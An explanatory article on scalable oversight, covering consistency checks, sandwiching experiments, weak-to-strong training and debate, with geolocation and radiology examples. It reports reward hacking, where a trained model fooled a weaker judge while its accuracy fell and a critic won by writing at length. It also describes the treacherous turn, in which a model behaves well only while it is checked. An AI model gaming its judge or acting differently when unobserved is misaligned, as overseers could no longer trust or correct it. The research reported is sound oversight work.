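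Automatic grading adds its own errors. The AI judge's scores differed from human graders' by about 12 points on average, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-4.1 and the experts. Averaging over 800 chains would largely cancel random errors, but not a consistent preference for one model's style. Talreja and colleagues expected a judge given the photograph to spot hallucinations better, but it agreed less with the human graders than a judge without it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that access to the image improved such judges by less than 5%. The judges often chose the answer that sounded more informative, even when they could answer the question correctly themselves.

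A more basic limit of the scoring method is that it measures agreement with human reasons. The experts scored only 56.7 against one another, although a paraphrase of an expert's chain scored 97.9. They often reached the right country from different clues and lost marks for not using each other's. Talreja and colleagues think it possible, though unlikely, that two entirely different sets of true clues could lead to the same country.

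The problem would be worse in radiology. REDMOD's reasons are measurements of tissue texture that no radiologist would write down, so those reasons would score close to zero even on cancers that it found and radiologists missed. A low score could therefore mean either that a model's reasons are bad or that it has found valid evidence humans don't use.

### Looking for contradictions

An overseer can sometimes prove that a model has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) check a model's answers to related questions against a rule that the true answers must satisfy. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, although the overseer can't tell which from the rule alone.

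The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a board has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring it changes nothing about the game. But in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's rating by more than 0.25. In a position from a real master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black made that move, Leela put the chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. A person can see that these two estimates conflict without being able to play as well as Leela.

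Giving Leela eight times as much search improved its play and made the contradictions three to seven times rarer, but did not eliminate them. An algorithm that deliberately looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

Photo geolocation allows a similar check. An overseer can crop a photograph in two ways and ask where each crop was taken. If the guesses are 3,000 km apart, at least one must be wrong by 1,500 km or more, because both crops show the same place. For two photographs taken s km apart, with guesses g km apart, the larger error is at least

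(g − s) ÷ 2

so two pictures from the same 10 km walk would work almost as well.

The overseer has to choose the change to the image carefully. Mirroring a photograph of a bare mountainside shouldn't change which country the model names. But mirroring a British street puts the traffic on the right, so a model that switches its answer to France may be reasoning well. Mirroring a chest X-ray makes the heart appear on the wrong side, as it does in a real but rare condition. Cropping can remove the only useful clue, and then a bad guess on the cropped image is no reason to distrust the guess on the full one.

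Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model that has wrongly learned that white posts with orange reflectors exist only in Germany will choose Germany for every crop that shows one. Similarly, REDMOD's consistent results on repeat scans don't show that its alarms are right.

Testers can use photographs with recorded coordinates to measure how well a check like this catches errors. Suppose a model names the wrong country for 80 of 1,000 photographs. When testers crop the pictures, it changes its answer on 20 of those 80 and on 40 of the 920 it got right. The check flags these 60 photographs, and a third of the original answers to them were wrong, so flagged answers deserve a second look. Among the other 940, the error rate is 6.4%, only slightly lower than the 8% overall.

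### Supervising a model with its own help

Contradictions expose some mistakes, but the overseer also needs a way to reach the right answer. Researchers are looking for ways to do this in their work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that may be more capable than their supervisors.

Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model better than all humans, except that the experts can check how well they did.

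In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that used an existing answer key instead of expert graders. Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to search.

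| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, using its best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did about ten points better than the model alone, and closed 55% and 63% of the gap between unaided people and experts. This is better than the usual result when people work with a stronger AI. One reason may be that they could question the model instead of just accepting or rejecting its answer. Several participants asked about each option in a new conversation to check whether the model's answers conflicted.

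The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the right answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out the strongest participant on each task, because each did better alone than the model, leaving four people per task. When the group's pooled answer to an exam question had 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

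Later work has not made this a dependable method. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites other researchers' findings that the benefits of human–AI teams depend heavily on the task. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which applies the sandwich design to documents, a non-expert steers the model and an expert judges how well the final document matches what the user wanted. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

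An ordinary sandwiching experiment relies on experts to grade the results, so it stops working once a model surpasses the best experts. Photo geolocation and radiology are among the few tasks where researchers can grade against recorded coordinates or biopsies instead, however good the model is. For example, GeoGuessr beginners could try to supervise a model better than Radu Casapu, and researchers would still know how often the beginners accepted a wrong location.

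### Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Sandwiching is a way to study how people judge answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's judgements. They used a small model in place of the human.

1. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes.
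2. The strong model trains on those labels.
3. A copy of the strong model trains on the correct labels, which shows how well it could have done.

They measured success by the share of the gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

A student scores 0% if it matches its supervisor's accuracy and 100% if it reaches the ceiling, which here is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels.

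In the team's image experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that classifies 56.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. It labelled 40,000 pictures for two stronger networks that had learned from unlabelled images. The researchers trained only a final layer on AlexNet's answers, then tested the networks on 10,000 other pictures.

| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | Gap recovered |
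|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students became more accurate than their teacher. Burns and colleagues attribute this to a strong model already having useful representations of the task, which the weak labels only need to draw out. But the stronger student still scored almost 11 points lower than the same model trained on correct labels. An overseer without those labels could not have measured the shortfall.

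In language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Rewarding it for keeping its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. For the largest student models, the training target became 25% the supervisor's label and 75% the student's own answer. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student confidently answers "yes", the target probability for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%. This helps when the student is right, but it also reinforces the student's confident mistakes.

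The method did particularly badly at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. This is a bad sign for oversight, because companies use preferences like these to train chatbots.

Papers from 2025 describe when the method works best:

- *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the supervisor and the student were closer in size.
- *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which the student's success depends on how accurate and well calibrated the supervisor is. Training for too long makes the student copy the supervisor's mistakes.
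- *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier to predict which questions the strong model could answer, so that researchers could rely less on weak labels for those. The classifier worked to some extent on new subjects and difficulty levels.
- *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a way to identify the more reliable of several weak supervisors when the new data differ from the old, as they often do between hospitals.

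A radiologist who labels training scans for a model that reads them better is in AlexNet's position. The model may learn to avoid the radiologist's random errors, but if the radiologist always misses the same kind of tumour, the model could learn to miss it too.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A second model can also help a weak overseer by looking for mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed that two models argue over an answer while a less capable judge decides which one is right. The authors hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy, because each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims.

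"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only six pixels of a digit and identified it correctly 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole digit, argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, and took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though it had to beat all nine possible wrong answers. In these debates, the dishonest debater had to commit to one digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

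The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. According to the paper, debate works only if the evidence is genuine. For example, it is useless to debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested debate with a judge that could not see the images. When two small vision models disagreed on a question about an image, each argued for its answer, and a larger text-only model chose between them. In disagreements involving the weakest vision model, that model alone was right 30.7% of the time and the judge was right 59.3% of the time. In disagreements involving the strongest, the model alone was right 55.0% of the time and the judge 60.5%. But the judge reached 59.9% when it questioned the strongest model without an opponent, so the opponent added very little. The models also debated only when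 they disagreed, so the judge never reviewed mistakes they shared.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied why debate helps in some cases and not others. One model solved programming or logic problems, another criticised each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

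People can benefit from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share who chose the true claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single model argued for one side. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

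The human result is encouraging but modest. The percentages match 38 and 53 people out of 92, which gives a 95% interval of 47% to 67% for the final score. The debates corrected some mistaken beliefs, but because that interval includes 50%, the study doesn't show that these readers ended up doing better than chance. Rhetoric can also sway people who judge debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a side presented its arguments could shift people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

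These experiments tested judges on models whose training had already finished. If developers train a model to win a judge's approval, it may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind showed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They knew the right answers but did not use them in training. During training, the judge's ratings kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

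Adding a critic made the judge harder to fool. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained a model on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak. When the true answers are unknown, nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

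The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. The limit prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

### Whether the methods carry over to tasks without known answers

A photograph has coordinates, but many important questions have no answer that anyone can look up. Someone may want to know whether a long research report draws the right conclusions, or whether a plan will have harmful effects decades later. Cotra suggests that methods which let less capable people match more capable ones have a good chance of continuing to work when the model is better than everyone. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

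1. On tasks with known answers, researchers can measure whether a method helps overseers accept right answers and reject wrong ones.
2. A method that doesn't use the known answers can run in the same way on a task that has none.
3. A method that works on many kinds of task, and for overseers with different levels of skill, probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them.
4. On tasks without known answers, models make similar mistakes and behave in similar ways.
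5. Therefore the method will probably work on those tasks too.

The results so far support the first premise much better than the third. Debate helped with some pairs of models but not others, and weak labels worked better for language tasks than for predicting people's preferences.

#### Missing feedback

A method may depend on known answers even if its instructions never mention them. In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants saw the right answer after each question. Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their results against the correct labels while choosing their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. A method that needs this kind of tuning may fail on a task where nobody can tell whether a change helped.

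Researchers can answer this objection by choosing a method, then testing it on an unfamiliar task and keeping the answers hidden until the end. Bowman and colleagues describe this as the eventual goal, with non-experts succeeding on the first attempt and without feedback. Geolocation and radiology suit such a test because the coordinates and biopsy results can stay hidden as long as necessary.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a model's accuracy using experts who can rule out an answer but don't know the right one. For example, suppose every patient has one of five diseases, and a specialist correctly rules out one of the four wrong ones, chosen at random. A model that is right 80% of the time will name the excluded disease in 20% × ¼ = 5% of cases. So if a model names the excluded disease 5% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05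 = 80%. But the method still needs someone who can rule out a wrong answer, which radiologists often can't do for a cancer that leaves no visible sign.

#### Questions that don't reduce to a checkable fact

People can settle an argument about where a photograph was taken by pointing to a road marking, but in other subjects experts may disagree even about the smallest parts of a question. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. If the overseer misjudges the experiment's relevance, any conclusion that relies on it could be wrong.

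The paper replies that dividing up a question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. It is unclear how often this holds for AI safety research. A commenter on Cotra's post is more pessimistic and compares the problem to that of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. The commenter points out that people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Cotra agrees that work that only looks good is a major danger, but thinks that attempting sandwich experiments could lead to better methods.

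#### Shared mistakes

Using several checks helps much less if they all miss the same errors. Suppose an overseer uses three checks, each of which catches 70% of a model's wrong answers. If the checks fail independently, only 2.7% (0.3³) of the wrong answers get past all three. But if 20% of the wrong answers are undetectable by any of them, more than 20% get through, even though each check still catches 70%.

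The checks described here could easily share failures. Two copies of the same model may hold the same false belief, so neither will challenge it in a debate. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may predict human judgements very well, which would make their supervisors' mistakes easier to learn. The small models that act as supervisors in the experiments may also make different kinds of mistakes from humans.

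Overseers can reduce the risk by combining checks that fail in different ways, such as models from different developers, or a person and a measuring instrument. For photographs and scans, researchers can count the errors that all the checks miss. That count is a useful warning, but it may underestimate missed errors in a new subject where the models and the overseer learned from the same inaccurate books.

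#### Different behaviour when nobody can check

The argument also assumes that a model will behave as it did in the tests. Cotra discusses a scenario called the treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well in training because it knows it is being trained, then causes harm once it is free to. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A model can cause a similar problem without planning to. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained learned what the judge would accept, and nobody without the true answers could have seen its accuracy fall.

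Cotra concedes that her proposal is not designed for the treacherous turn, and she is unsure how much it would help. She argues that smaller cases will probably appear first, while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that researchers who already supervise capable models will be better placed to study those cases. She adds that much of the danger from AI comes from more ordinary failures, which her proposal addresses more directly.

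A hospital could mix old scans with known biopsy results into a model's daily work, which would make it harder for the model to behave well only when it is being checked. If the model gives bad answers on 1% of cases, there is a 95% chance that it will give at least one bad answer on 300 hidden test scans. This works only if the model can't tell the old scans from the new ones. It also requires cases with known answers, which don't exist for some questions.
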